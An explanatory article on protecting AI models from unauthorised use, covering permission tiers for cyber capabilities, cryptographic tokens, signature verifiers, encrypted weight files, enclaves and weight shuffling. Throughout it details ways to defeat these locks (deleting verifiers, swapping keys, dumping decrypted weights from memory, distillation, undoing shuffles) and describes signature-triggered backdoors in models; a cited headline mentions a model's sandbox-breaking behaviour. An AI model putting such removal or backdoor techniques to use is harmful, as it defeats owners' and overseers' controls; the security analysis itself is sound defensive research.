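# Protecting AI models from unauthorised use: cryptographic permissions and access control trained into the model

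## Requiring permission to run a model

Access control for AI models limits who can run a trained model and which of its capabilities they can use. A developer may want such limits for commercial reasons, because training a large model is expensive and unpaid copies earn nothing, or for safety, because some capabilities are dangerous if misused. Cryptography provides ways to prove that a person has permission, and machine learning researchers have tried to train models that work properly only for people who have it.

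Unauthorised use takes two forms. In the first, someone runs a copy of the model that the owner never licensed to them, for example after stealing the files or downloading them after a leak, as many people did with Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023. In the second, someone who is allowed to use the model gains access to a capability that the owner has reserved for others, such as writing working attacks on software. An authorised user is someone the owner has permitted to use the model or the restricted capability. A credential is what that user presents to gain access, such as a password, key, signature or token.

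Much of the older research concerns what an owner can do after a model is stolen. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls this passive verification. The owner hides a watermark in the model and later uses it to show that a suspect model is a copy. This may support a legal claim, but the thief can run the model in the meantime. The survey focuses on active authorisation control, which gives people without permission very poor results or none. The schemes it lists include shuffling the weights, slightly damaging the few most important parameters, hiding tokens in the input, embedding "passports" in the network and holding keys in hardware.

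### Why a server can refuse and a file cannot

A trained neural network is a fairly short description of its structure and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs, and running the model means combining them with an input using arithmetic. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a set of security recommendations, describes the weights as the core intellectual property and operational logic of an AI system. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

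Many commercial developers therefore keep the weights on their own machines. When a user sends a request over the network, the developer's software looks up the account, decides whether to pass the request to the model, and can inspect the answer before sending it back. The user has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot reach the weights. If the software refuses a request, the user cannot bypass the refusal by running the model themselves.

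Anthropic offers the same underlying model at two levels of access, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden kinds. When they block a request to Fable, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Classifiers also block some harmless requests. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If so,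 many of the earlier blocks were probably false alarms.

Anthropic's test of another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, shows how the filters' effect depends on the user's permissions. Anthropic restricts the model because security teams need the same skill to find and repair a flaw that criminals need to exploit it, a problem that its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Approved users can now hold one of three permission tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user is authorised to test, and Specialized Access serves a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without special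 access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

The model was the same each time, so the rise from zero to 34 comes from the filters. The 16 remaining failures presumably reflect the limits of the model's skill. These are the company's own figures, and we can learn little from this kind of benchmark about an impostor who gets through the vetting.

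OpenAI runs a comparable programme, but some of the difference in access is trained into the model. Verified defenders get GPT‑5.5 with looser filters. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also describes a variant that OpenAI trained to be more permissive for more specialised work, such as testing an attack against a live system. OpenAI requires participants to use phishing-resistant account security. A thief who takes over a verified account gains whatever access that account has.

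Once a model's weights are released, checks on the developer's computers can no longer control who runs it, because users can run the model without those computers. Anyone who holds the weights and code has white-box access, meaning they can inspect and change both as well as run them. The weights do nothing until a program reads them, and the user chooses the program. If the developer supplies one that asks for a password before loading the weights, the user can write another that does not.

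There are good reasons to release a model's weights, even though keeping them private would avoid the difficulty. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model without sending patients' records to an outside company. Users of a remote service also depend on a supplier who can change the model or filter their inputs without asking. Open weights give users privacy and independence, but the owner loses both payment and any means of enforcing safety rules. The paper proposes a compromise, also called OML (for open-access, monetizable and loyal), which builds permission checks into freely distributed models. Like every other attempt to control the use of a model outside the owner's server, it needs a restriction that is distributed with the model file.

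### Keys, signatures and further training

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. Customers do it to adapt a general model to their own work, and it usually costs far less than the original training. It can also change behaviour that the developer meant to be permanent, including trained-in refusals, because that behaviour is stored in the weights that fine-tuning adjusts.

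**Encryption** scrambles data so that only someone with the key can recover it. RAND recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, which makes a stolen file useless without the key. With ordinary encryption, however, the weights must be decrypted before the processor can compute with them, and a user who controls the machine may then be able to copy them from its memory.

A **digital signature** is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message, and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. If the message changes, the signature fails verification. For a well-designed scheme, nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key, even after seeing many signatures on other messages. This suits distributed models, because an attacker with white-box access can read everything in the file, including any password stored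 in plain text. A public key stored there would let the attacker check signatures without helping them forge any.

**A static key** is a credential that stays the same every time it is used. It is convenient because authorised users who have the key need nothing more from the owner and can work offline. But anyone who learns the key can reuse it. If a single customer posts it online, anyone with a copy of the model can use it, and the owner cannot change the key that existing copies accept.

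**A per-use token** is a credential that the owner issues for one input and that doesn't work for any other, so a leaked token does little harm. In OML, the user computes a value h(x) from the input x, for instance a cryptographic commitment, which ties the user to the input without disclosing it. The owner combines h(x) with a secret key to make the token, and the user runs the model on the input and token together. However, the user must contact the owner before every use, and so loses some of the independence that came with having the weights. Also, if h(x) conceals the input, the owner can count and charge for uses but cannot judge whether a request is dangerous.

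### Forgery and removal

A lock on a model must prevent both forgery and removal. Forgery means gaining access with a credential that the owner never issued. Removal means obtaining a version of the model that gives full-quality output without a credential. A lock that prevents only one of these fails, because an attacker can use the other.

Cheng and colleagues turn these questions into games, which is how cryptographers usually define security. A game specifies what the attacker receives and what counts as a win, and a scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic resources wins with more than a small probability. In both of their games, the attacker has full white-box access to the locked model. The attacker can also query the owner's authorisation service up to N times, as a customer would, and so collect up to N inputs with working tokens and the corresponding answers.

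Write M for the original model, L for the locked one, and d for a measure of how far apart two outputs are. In the game of permission forgery, the attacker sees a fresh input z, one that was not among the N queries, and must produce a token p for it. The attacker wins if

d(L(z, p), M(z)) ≤ ε_utility,

that is, if the locked model with the attacker's token gives an answer as close to the original's as an authorised user would get.

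In the game of model extraction, the attacker must hand over a stand-alone model M′ that needs no token. Only then does a referee draw the fresh input z, and the attacker wins if

d(M′(z), M(z)) ≤ ε_utility.

Because the attacker commits to M′ before the draw, a copy that works on only a few chosen inputs will seldom win. The definition also limits the attacker's running time, because with unlimited time and data anyone could train an equivalent model from scratch. Cheng and colleagues aim to make removing the lock as hard as retraining the model from scratch.

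The forgery game uses a broader definition of forgery than everyday speech does. An attacker wins against a static key after a single query, because the key that came with the first answer also unlocks the model for every later input. This counts as forgery even though the owner issued the key. A static key may be impossible to guess and still be very easy to pass on. The extraction game has a sharp threshold, so an attacker whose copy falls slightly short of it loses the game but may still have a model good enough for their purpose.

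Security is only part of what an owner wants, because a lock that ruined the model for paying customers would also keep thieves out. Cheng and colleagues therefore attach three measures to every scheme:

- *Quality lost for authorised users*, ε_utility. With a valid token, the locked model's output must stay within this distance of the original's: d(L(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility.
- *Quality denied to others*, ε_robust. With an invalid token, the output must lie further than this from the original's: d(L(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.
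- *Added computation*, ε_overhead. An authorised run may cost at most 1 + ε_overhead times as much as a run of the original. A value of 0.1 allows 10% more computation.

A good scheme has small values for the first and last of these and a large value for ε_robust. Xue and colleagues give a similar list: performance for each group of users, overhead, and identities that an attacker cannot forge. They complain that researchers had mostly judged protection schemes by standards made for watermarks.

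A suitable distance d depends on the kind of model. For an image classifier, the share of images that get a different label works well enough. Two answers from a language model can differ in almost every word and be equally useful, so a large distance does not by itself prove that the lock has made the model less useful to unauthorised users. If the owner restricts a single capability, the quality denied to those users has to be measured with tests of that capability, because an average over all requests would include tasks that everyone is allowed to do.

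### Three routes to removal

An attacker wins the extraction game by obtaining a free-standing model, regardless of the method. The method depends on the lock, and some methods require considerably more resources than others.

The easiest attack is to remove the check. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with a simple wrapper, a program that verifies a signature on h(x), runs the model M if the signature is valid and returns nothing otherwise. Someone with white-box access can find the line where the program branches and delete it, leaving M to run with no loss of quality. This takes no training data and hardly any computing, and it works however strong the signature scheme is. A variant leaves the code in place but tampers with it as it runs, so that the verification step reports success for any token.

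If the restriction is in the weights, there may be no such line to delete, but the attacker can try to remove the lock by fine-tuning. They continue training the model on examples of good answers given without a credential, until it gives good answers to everybody. This takes the weights, some computing power and suitable examples, so a useful test of any lock measures how many examples the attack needs and how much of the original quality it restores. Both probably depend a lot on whether the lock removed the capability or only hid it. A few examples may be enough if the model still has the capability and only the condition for showing it has to change, but if the capability is absent, the attacker has to teach it again.

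The remaining route is distillation, in which an authorised user, or someone working with one, records many of the model's answers and trains a different model to reproduce them. The copy has no lock. Distillation requires no access to the weights, so it also threatens a developer who keeps everything on a server. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" when outsiders train on Claude's outputs. The copy's quality depends on how many answers the attacker can collect, and Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. An owner can ration the answers, but this also restricts honest customers who need many of them.

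The two main families of lock are vulnerable to different attacks. An external check is an authorisation test separate from the model's learned computation. It can use a digital signature, which makes forgery impractical, but users who run the model on their own machines can remove the check. A trained-in lock is an access restriction that the model learned in training and carries in its weights, so it has no obvious part to remove. But the model learned from examples what a valid credential looks like, so an attacker may find something else that it treats the same way, or may copy a working credential. The claim to test is therefore that external checks resist forgery but not removal, and that the reverse is true of trained-in locks. Parameter locks fall between the two families. They alter or withhold some of a trained model's weights until a key restores them.

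## A digital signature check attached to an image classifier

The simplest kind of external check is a signature verifier that runs beside an unmodified model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built one for image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list.

The design comes from research on attacks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly adds a backdoor, which changes the model's output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is a valid digital signature, hidden in small changes to the loan application, only someone with the company's signing key can produce it, and the bank has practically no chance of activating the backdoor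 in testing. Ngo and colleagues use the same parts for access control in their user-authentication protocol, which gives the classifier's true answer to users with a valid signature and a scrambled answer to everyone else.

### From key to answer

The protocol needs a finished classifier and a pair of keys. The authorised user holds the secret key, sk, and the verifier contains the matching public key, vk. A request then goes through four steps:

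1. The user submits a batch of images together with sk. The system takes the first image and converts part of it into a string of bytes, the message m.
2. The system signs m with the key that the user supplied, which produces a signature σ.
3. The verifier tests whether σ is a valid signature of m under vk.
4. The classifier computes a score for every possible label. If σ is valid, the system returns these scores unchanged, and if not, it scrambles them first.

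To scramble the scores, the system computes a keyed hash, a number that depends on the message and a key and looks random to anyone without the key. It uses this number to pick a label, then swaps that label's score with the highest score. This gives the top score to a more or less random label instead of the classifier's real choice.

Ngo and colleagues tested the protocol with ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 labels) and ImageNet (1,000 labels). With a valid key, accuracy was 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, the same as the classifier scores on its own. With an invalid key, it fell to 9.91% and 0.09%. Random guessing would give 10% and 0.1%, so the scrambling leaves nothing useful in the top label.

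Authorised users lose no quality because the verifier doesn't alter the classifier. The added delay is less certain, since the team timed only the attack version of their design. In that version, extracting a signature hidden in the pixels took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image with ResNet-18 when using the longer of two signature types. The authentication protocol doesn't hide its signature in the image, so it should avoid most of this delay.

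Accuracy counts only the top label, however, and the scrambled list still contains all the original scores, with two of them in the wrong place. If the service returned the whole list, an unauthorised user could read the classifier's second and third choices from it. They could also find its first choice by submitting the same picture twice with a slightly different corner, so that the hash picks a different label each time. Three labels would then have noticeably different scores in the two lists. Two of them would each have the highest score once, and the third would be the classifier's real first choice. A service can prevent this by returning only the top label or by refusing the request.

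### Why forging a signature is infeasible

The security of the check depends on a property called strong unforgeability. Goldwasser and colleagues define it with a game in which the attacker knows the public key and can request signatures on any messages they like. The attacker wins by producing a valid pair of message and signature that they did not receive in this way. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. The argument for the lock then runs as follows:

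1. The system returns the true output only if the verifier accepts a pair (m, σ).
2. The verifier accepts a pair only if σ is a valid signature of m under vk.
3. An attacker without sk may know vk and may have collected many valid pairs.
4. Suppose this attacker gets a new pair accepted. They have then produced a valid signature that nobody gave them, which is a forgery.
5. The signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, so no realistic attacker can do this except with negligible probability.

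Only the last premise is an assumption about mathematics. Strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Ngo and colleagues use Dilithium2, whose designers meant it to withstand quantum computers as well. Anyone who found a way to forge new credentials for the classifier could also forge Dilithium2 signatures in general.

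The argument covers the security of the credential, but it doesn't guarantee that an unauthorised user never gets a correct answer. On CIFAR-10, a user with an invalid key still gets the right label about one time in ten by chance.

Guessing the secret is no more promising. A 128-bit secret has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker would need to try half of them on average, which at a trillion values a second would take about 5.4 × 10^18 years, nearly 400 million times the age of the universe. A billion machines, each working at that speed, would still need more than five billion years.

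A long secret is not enough by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a simpler trigger without a signature. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups and check whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as specified by a secret pattern of n bits. With n = 128, a given input passes by chance with a probability of about 3 × 10^-39. But the model has to contain the pattern to check it, so anyone who reads the model or studies enough passing examples can construct inputs that pass. A signature verifier avoids this problem because it contains only the public key, which doesn't help anyone produce a valid signature.

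### What the signature covers

The fourth step of the argument covers only new pairs of message and signature, not an attacker who reuses an old pair. Protection against reuse therefore depends heavily on how much of the input the message includes.

In the original backdoor, the signature covers the rest of the input. An attacker who changes anything needs a new signature, so any new input that passes the check is a forgery. Ngo and colleagues reuse this proof but allow the signed message to be just one feature of the input. In their authentication experiments, the message is a square of about 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of the first image in each batch, which they chose for efficiency. A resized ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels, so the signature covers about 0.05% of the first image and none of the others.

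If the service accepts signatures directly, one leaked signature and the patch it belongs to work as a static key. Someone who has both can paste the patch into the corner of any picture, put that picture first in a batch and fill the rest of the batch with whatever they want classified. The message is the same as before, so the old signature passes, and they can repeat this as often as they like without forging a signature. Photographs with a plain white corner all produce the same message, so a signature for one works for the others without any pasting.

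In the protocol as described, the user sends the secret key sk to the system, which does the signing, so an outsider has no signature to replay. But this makes sk a static key sent with every request, and anyone who intercepts it or can read the receiving machine's memory can sign any message. Users normally keep the secret key on their own computer and send only signatures, and with that arrangement the small patch becomes a serious weakness.

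In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, the owner makes each per-use token from h(x), where x is the input. If h is a cryptographic hash of the entire image, changing one pixel changes h(x), and the old token fails. Someone who steals a token can therefore use it only to resubmit an image that its buyer has already submitted. To protect a batch, h must be computed over every image in it. This would probably add little computation, because hashing an image takes far less work than classifying it.

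The other difference is who holds the signing key. If users sign their own requests, a thief who steals a user's key can sign whole images as easily as patches. If the owner issues each token, users don't hold a signing key that could be stolen.

Web engineers have dealt with the same problem. *RFC 9421*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for signing web requests, warns that an attacker may take the signature from one request and attach it to another. It advises applications to sign a request's content as well as its headers. It also discusses signing timestamps and nonces (values meant to be used only once). An owner who charges for each use of a model would need something similar, because even a token bound to the whole image lets its holder submit that image again.

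### Deleting the verifier

Better coverage would repair the weakness to replay, but it would not help against a user who has the model's files. With M again for the original model and L for the locked one, the wrapper that Cheng and colleagues use as their example is

L(x, p) = M(x) if Verify(vk, h(x), p) accepts, and no output otherwise.

M appears in this formula as a complete, working model, so deleting the condition leaves it intact, however strong the signature scheme is.

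The lock on the image classifier has the same structure, except that unauthorised users get scrambled scores instead of no output. It may be even easier to remove, because the system computes the true scores for every user before scrambling them, and an attacker who controls the program can read them at that point. This attacker wins the extraction game without any authorised queries, since the model they hand over is the original classifier and its outputs match exactly.

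An attacker who can edit the model could also leave the verifier in place, replace its public key with one of their own, and then sign valid requests themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues use this substitution in their proof that seeing valid examples doesn't help an attacker. They imagine someone who generates a new pair of keys, puts the new public key into the model and makes the examples without help. This works because nothing else in the model depends on which key the verifier contains.

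Ngo and colleagues present the separation between verifier and classifier as an advantage. Many watermarks are behaviours that the network has learned, so they can reduce its accuracy, and fine-tuning can erase them. A separate verifier has neither problem. The team prove that their watermark, which uses the same kind of verifier, persists through any modification of the classifier. The complete model is a pair (C, V), where C is the classifier and V the verifier. Signing and verifying do not use the weights of C, so if someone changes C to C′, then (C′, V) still recognises valid signatures.

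The proof assumes that V stays the same. That is reasonable for an honest customer who fine-tunes the classifier for their own pictures, but an attacker has no reason to leave V alone. The independence that protects the check from changes to the classifier also means that C does not use anything in V, so an attacker can remove V and leave C intact.

A stronger persistence result has the same limit. Goldwasser and colleagues combine three copies of a network and use the majority output. A small change to any one weight cannot alter the majority, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, leaves all the weights unchanged. However, an attacker who can edit the file can delete two of the copies and train the third normally.

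Ngo and colleagues claim security only against attackers with black-box access. They list this strict requirement as a limitation and leave white-box attackers to future research. Under black-box access, the lock gives some protection against distillation because outsiders who record the model's answers collect scrambled labels, although authorised users can still copy the model. But an owner who keeps the model on a server can also refuse outsiders with an ordinary account check.

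The restriction is harder to reconcile with tracing leaks, another use the team proposes. They simulate 100 users, each with their own copy of the model and their own set of assigned labels for 100 test pictures. Every copy scores 100% on its own user's labels. On other users' labels the average is 10.04% for CIFAR-10 and 0.10% for ImageNet, so an owner who finds a leaked copy can tell whose it was. But a user with a copy will normally have white-box access to it, and can delete the verifier before passing the copy on.

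An owner could try to make the verifier harder to find or reach, for example by writing it as extra layers of the network or running it in protected hardware. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide theirs from someone who inspects the model. For certain simple networks, they built a different backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. Its trigger is a fixed set of numbers that the attacker adds to the input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find those numbers and reuse them on any other input. The hidden version therefore lacks the protection against copying that signatures provide, and in 2022 the team listed combining undetectability with this protection as an open problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a backdoor carried in the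 weights, but proposes it as a way to prove who trained a model rather than to control who may use it.

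## Encrypted weight files and secure enclaves

If the owner encrypts the weights, a user who deletes the signature check is left with meaningless numbers. But the user's machine still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because methods of computing directly on encrypted weights are far too slow for large models. How much protection encryption gives depends on where the weights are decrypted and who can read them there.

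### Encrypting the file

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an encrypted file format for language models. It extends Safetensors, a format in which many developers publish their models. A Safetensors file stores a model's weights in blocks called tensors, such as the matrices in a layer, and starts with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor separately and leaves the header readable so that existing software can still find them. An owner who has fine-tuned a public model can encrypt only the new parts.

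Each tensor has its own randomly generated key. A master key encrypts these tensor keys, and the header stores the encrypted keys, so an authorised user needs only the master key. The master key is not in the file. It can come from a key broker, a server that releases keys to users who meet the owner's policy, for example by having a valid licence or using an approved machine. The header also contains this policy, and the owner signs the header, so if a user swaps in a more permissive policy, the header will fail the broker's signature check.

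When a user opens the file, the loader verifies the signature and checks the part of the policy that concerns the local machine. It then sends the broker the header and measurements of the machine, such as a device identifier. The broker verifies the signature again, applies its own part of the policy and returns the master key. The loader can then recover the tensor keys, and it decrypts each tensor when the model first uses it. Zhu and colleagues have built a prototype of the format and the loader but leave integration with a broker to future work.

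Almost all of the slowdown from encryption occurs during loading. With the widely used library Hugging Face Transformers, encryption increased the loading time of the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 from 21.2 to 107.7 seconds. Once loaded, the model produced 10.4 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 10.3 without encryption. Decryption caused only a small part of the delay. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, it took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. Most of the rest was spent copying data within memory, which better code could probably reduce.

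Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who has the whole file but not the keys. The tests used 256-bit keys, so a thief who copies the file from a disk or intercepts the download cannot use it.

A paying customer, by contrast, could get around the encryption. The master key is static, so a customer who obtains it can pass it on to anyone who has the same file. The customer may not need to share the key, because the loader keeps the decrypted tensors in ordinary memory and the CryptoTensors library saves files unencrypted unless the user gives it encryption settings. A customer could therefore load the model and save an unencrypted copy in a few minutes, with no loss of quality. A customer who controls the loader can also avoid the local part of the policy by making the loader skip the check or report a false device identifier.

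### Encrypted models in phone apps

This weakness matters for phone apps because many contain a model that recognises faces or reads bank cards, and a determined owner of the phone can inspect the app's memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone could take them by unpacking the app.

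For the encrypted models, the team wrote a tool that runs the app and copies the model from memory just before the app frees that memory. By then the app has decrypted the whole model. The team report that they recovered models from 66% of the apps that protected their models. They deliberately kept the tool simple, to represent a knowledgeable but not very skilled attacker, and regard their results as a conservative estimate of the problem. Some owners had encrypted their models several times, which didn't help because the app had to undo all of the encryption before it could use the model.

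One theft can affect many apps, because suppliers sell the same model to different developers. Just 18 of the extracted models appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. The figure of 66% presumably refers to the apps that the team ran. Some suppliers also check an app's licence before releasing the decryption key, much as a key broker would. The team found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies, and considered this a likely sign of illegal use.

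In a pilot study for *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the 2020 tool's method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of the models. Some of the copied models lacked descriptions of their inputs and outputs and couldn't be used under standard conditions without them. In other cases the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the tool copied memory that didn't contain the model. Huang and colleagues dealt with the missing descriptions by recording the app's function calls as it ran, but they did not try to list every custom decryption function.

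Unusual code can therefore slow a thief down, but the readable weights are still in memory. They are usually not hard to find, according to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component that runs AI models on the phone, because most programs that run models are open source. Someone with full control of a phone can therefore identify the function that loads a model and copy the model as it passes through.

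### Releasing the key only to an enclave

An enclave is meant to close this gap. It is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents even with control of the operating system. If the weights are decrypted only inside the enclave, the user can run the model without seeing them.

Before releasing a key, the broker needs evidence that it is talking to the right program in a real enclave and not to an imitation. The procedure that supplies this evidence is called attestation. A typical exchange works like this:

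1. The user starts the owner's loading program inside an enclave. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the program's code.
2. The broker sends a random number, and the program generates a new pair of encryption keys.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the program's new public key. Its signing key ultimately depends on a secret in the chip.
4. The broker verifies this signature with the chip maker's certificates. It compares the hash with a list of approved programs and checks the user's licence.
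5. The broker encrypts the master key with the program's public key, so that only the program inside the enclave can read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights within the protected area, runs the model and gives the user only its answers.

The random number prevents the user from replaying an old report. The hash protects the licence check. If a user deletes the check, the program's hash no longer matches and the broker withholds the key. The loader can no longer give false information about the machine either, because the processor signs the report. CryptoTensors policies can already require attestation reports, so the format could be used this way.

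If everything works, the user has only black-box access to the model, even though it runs on their own machine. They can still distil it. A stolen licence may still work, but the broker receives every key request and can refuse one from an unexpected machine. The approved program also needs careful checking, because a bug that let it print its own memory would leak the weights despite a valid attestation report.

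### Which machines can do this

For years, enclaves were too small and too slow for large models. They were part of the main processor, while large models depend on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that running a model entirely inside an enclave made each answer take 112 times as long. On phones, more than half of the apps with models in the 2020 survey used a GPU, which an enclave could not easily or efficiently access.

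Cheng and colleagues concluded in their 2024 paper on OML that large models could not yet be protected in this way. That is no longer always true in data centres. Newer designs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect a whole virtual machine instead of one small program, and some GPUs can now join the protected area. Such a GPU provides its own attestation report, blocks the host computer from reading its memory and exchanges encrypted data with the main processor. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this, which Nvidia calls confidential computing.

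An H100, a common Hopper card, has 80 GB of memory, which is enough for some large models. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 took up about 61 GiB. A model too large for one card has to be divided among several, and the connections between them then need protection too.

Suitable chips are on the market, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) said in *Game of Arrows* that GPUs with enclaves were not yet widely available commercially. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still describes limited availability as an obstacle. GPUs with enclaves are also data-centre products. An ordinary laptop or phone has nothing comparable for its GPU, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion still largely holds on those machines.

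Some researchers are trying to fit whole models into the enclaves that phones already have. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system for TrustZone, the enclave technology in Arm processors. One difficulty is that keeping the weights permanently in protected memory takes up space on the phone, but removing them between uses delays the next answer. In most research on consumer devices, however, only a small part of the computation runs in the enclave.

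### TransLinkGuard and partial shielding

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) leaves nearly all of the model on an ordinary GPU but shuffles its weights. The enclave stores the secret order and rearranges the data so that the shuffled weights give the right answer.

For example, suppose a layer receives the numbers (2, 5) and multiplies them by the weights (3, 4), giving 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. The owner swaps the weights to (4, 3). Someone who runs the layer without swapping the input gets 2 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 23, which is wrong. If the enclave also swaps the input to (5, 2), the result is 5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 26 again.

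In a real model, the input x is a row of perhaps thousands of numbers and the weights form a matrix W. Let π be a permutation matrix, which rearranges the numbers in a row when it multiplies them, and let πᵀ be its transpose, which reverses the rearrangement. The owner replaces W with W′ = πᵀW. With a correctly rearranged input, the GPU then computes

(xπ)(πᵀW) = x(ππᵀ)W = xW,

because ππᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The enclave doesn't need to multiply by W at all, only to put numbers in a different order.

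Each layer of the model has its own secret order, so data that leaves layer i in the order πᵢ must enter the next layer in the order πᵢ₊₁. If the enclave simply made this change, a user could compare the numbers going in with those coming out and read off the order. Li and colleagues prevent this by placing one of the layer's large multiplications in the middle of the step:

1. The GPU computes an intermediate result a and passes it to the enclave.
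2. The enclave adds a random mask m, which it uses only once, and shuffles the sum. The GPU receives (a + m)πᵢ₊₁.
3. The GPU multiplies this by πᵢ₊₁ᵀW_b, its shuffled copy of the layer's last weight matrix. The shuffles cancel, leaving aW_b + mW_b.
4. The enclave subtracts mW_b, which the owner or the enclave has calculated in advance. It then finishes the layer's remaining light arithmetic and puts the result in the order that the next layer needs.

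Li and colleagues describe this as authorising every request, because nobody can get a correct answer without the enclave's help at every layer. The basic protocol ties the model to a machine, so that copied weights don't work elsewhere, but it doesn't identify the person making the request. An owner who also wants to check a licence would have to add that check to the enclave's program.

The extra computation that TransLinkGuard runs inside the enclave came to 0.0115% of total operations for Meta's LLaMA2-7B and stayed below 0.1% for all five models tested. Earlier schemes that ran parts of the model in the enclave needed between 3% and 38%. TransLinkGuard also changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

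Li and colleagues counted operations but did not measure delays, a limitation they acknowledge. The delays could be much longer than the operation counts suggest, because data has to travel between the GPU and the enclave at every layer. Zhou and colleagues timed a related scheme on one block of BERT, a fairly small language model. The block took 923 milliseconds, of which GPU computation took only about 6, transfers took 390, and recovering the correct results inside the enclave took 461. This was a Python prototype, and a finished product would surely be faster, but operation counts are clearly a poor guide to delay.

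### How attackers undo the shuffle

A layer of width 4,096, as in LLaMA, has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. Li and colleagues therefore considered it impossible to recover the weights by guessing.

The TransLinkGuard paper also tests an attacker who copies the shuffled weights and fine-tunes them on less than 1% of the training data. The baseline is an attacker with only black-box access, who knows the model's structure but has none of its weights. On average, copies made from the shuffled weights were 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box attacker's, while copies of an unprotected model were 2.5 times as accurate. On school mathematics problems, the original LLaMA2-7B model scored 42.68%, and the copy made from its shuffled weights scored 0.47%.

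In another test, the attacker knew how the scheme worked and tried to train a replacement for the protected step. The replacement included about a third of the network's parameters, and the resulting copy of LLaMA2-7B scored 5.29% on the same problems. Both attacks used training to try to get around the shuffling, and neither tried to work out the order from the weights themselves.

Wang, Dong and colleagues found a way to undo the shuffling when the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Each column of a weight matrix can be treated as a vector, and after fine-tuning it still points in nearly the same direction as the matching column in the public model. Shuffling changes the columns' positions but not their directions, so an attacker can download the public model, find the closest match for each column and put the columns back in order. Li and colleagues shuffle some matrices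 by rows, but the same reasoning applies to rows.

The team tested this attack on five schemes that disguise weights with operations that need little compute, such as shuffling and scaling. After some fine-tuning, the stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as a black-box attacker's, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. The huge number of possible column orders did not stop the attack, because the attacker could match the columns one by one instead of guessing the whole order at once.

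Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which adds multiples of a secret arrow to the columns so that their directions change as well. It worked well in their own tests, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to break it, and Zhou and colleagues broke it again in a study of several schemes.

Some enclaves change their secret keys from time to time so that an attacker can't collect much information about any one key. Zhou and colleagues' attack exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. By comparing at least four versions, the attack finds the few directions in which the disguise was added and removes it. It then matches the columns with those of the public model and fine-tunes the result with at most 1% of the training data. TransLinkGuard uses fixed orders and adds no such disguise,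 so the attack on it relies mainly on the matching with the public model.

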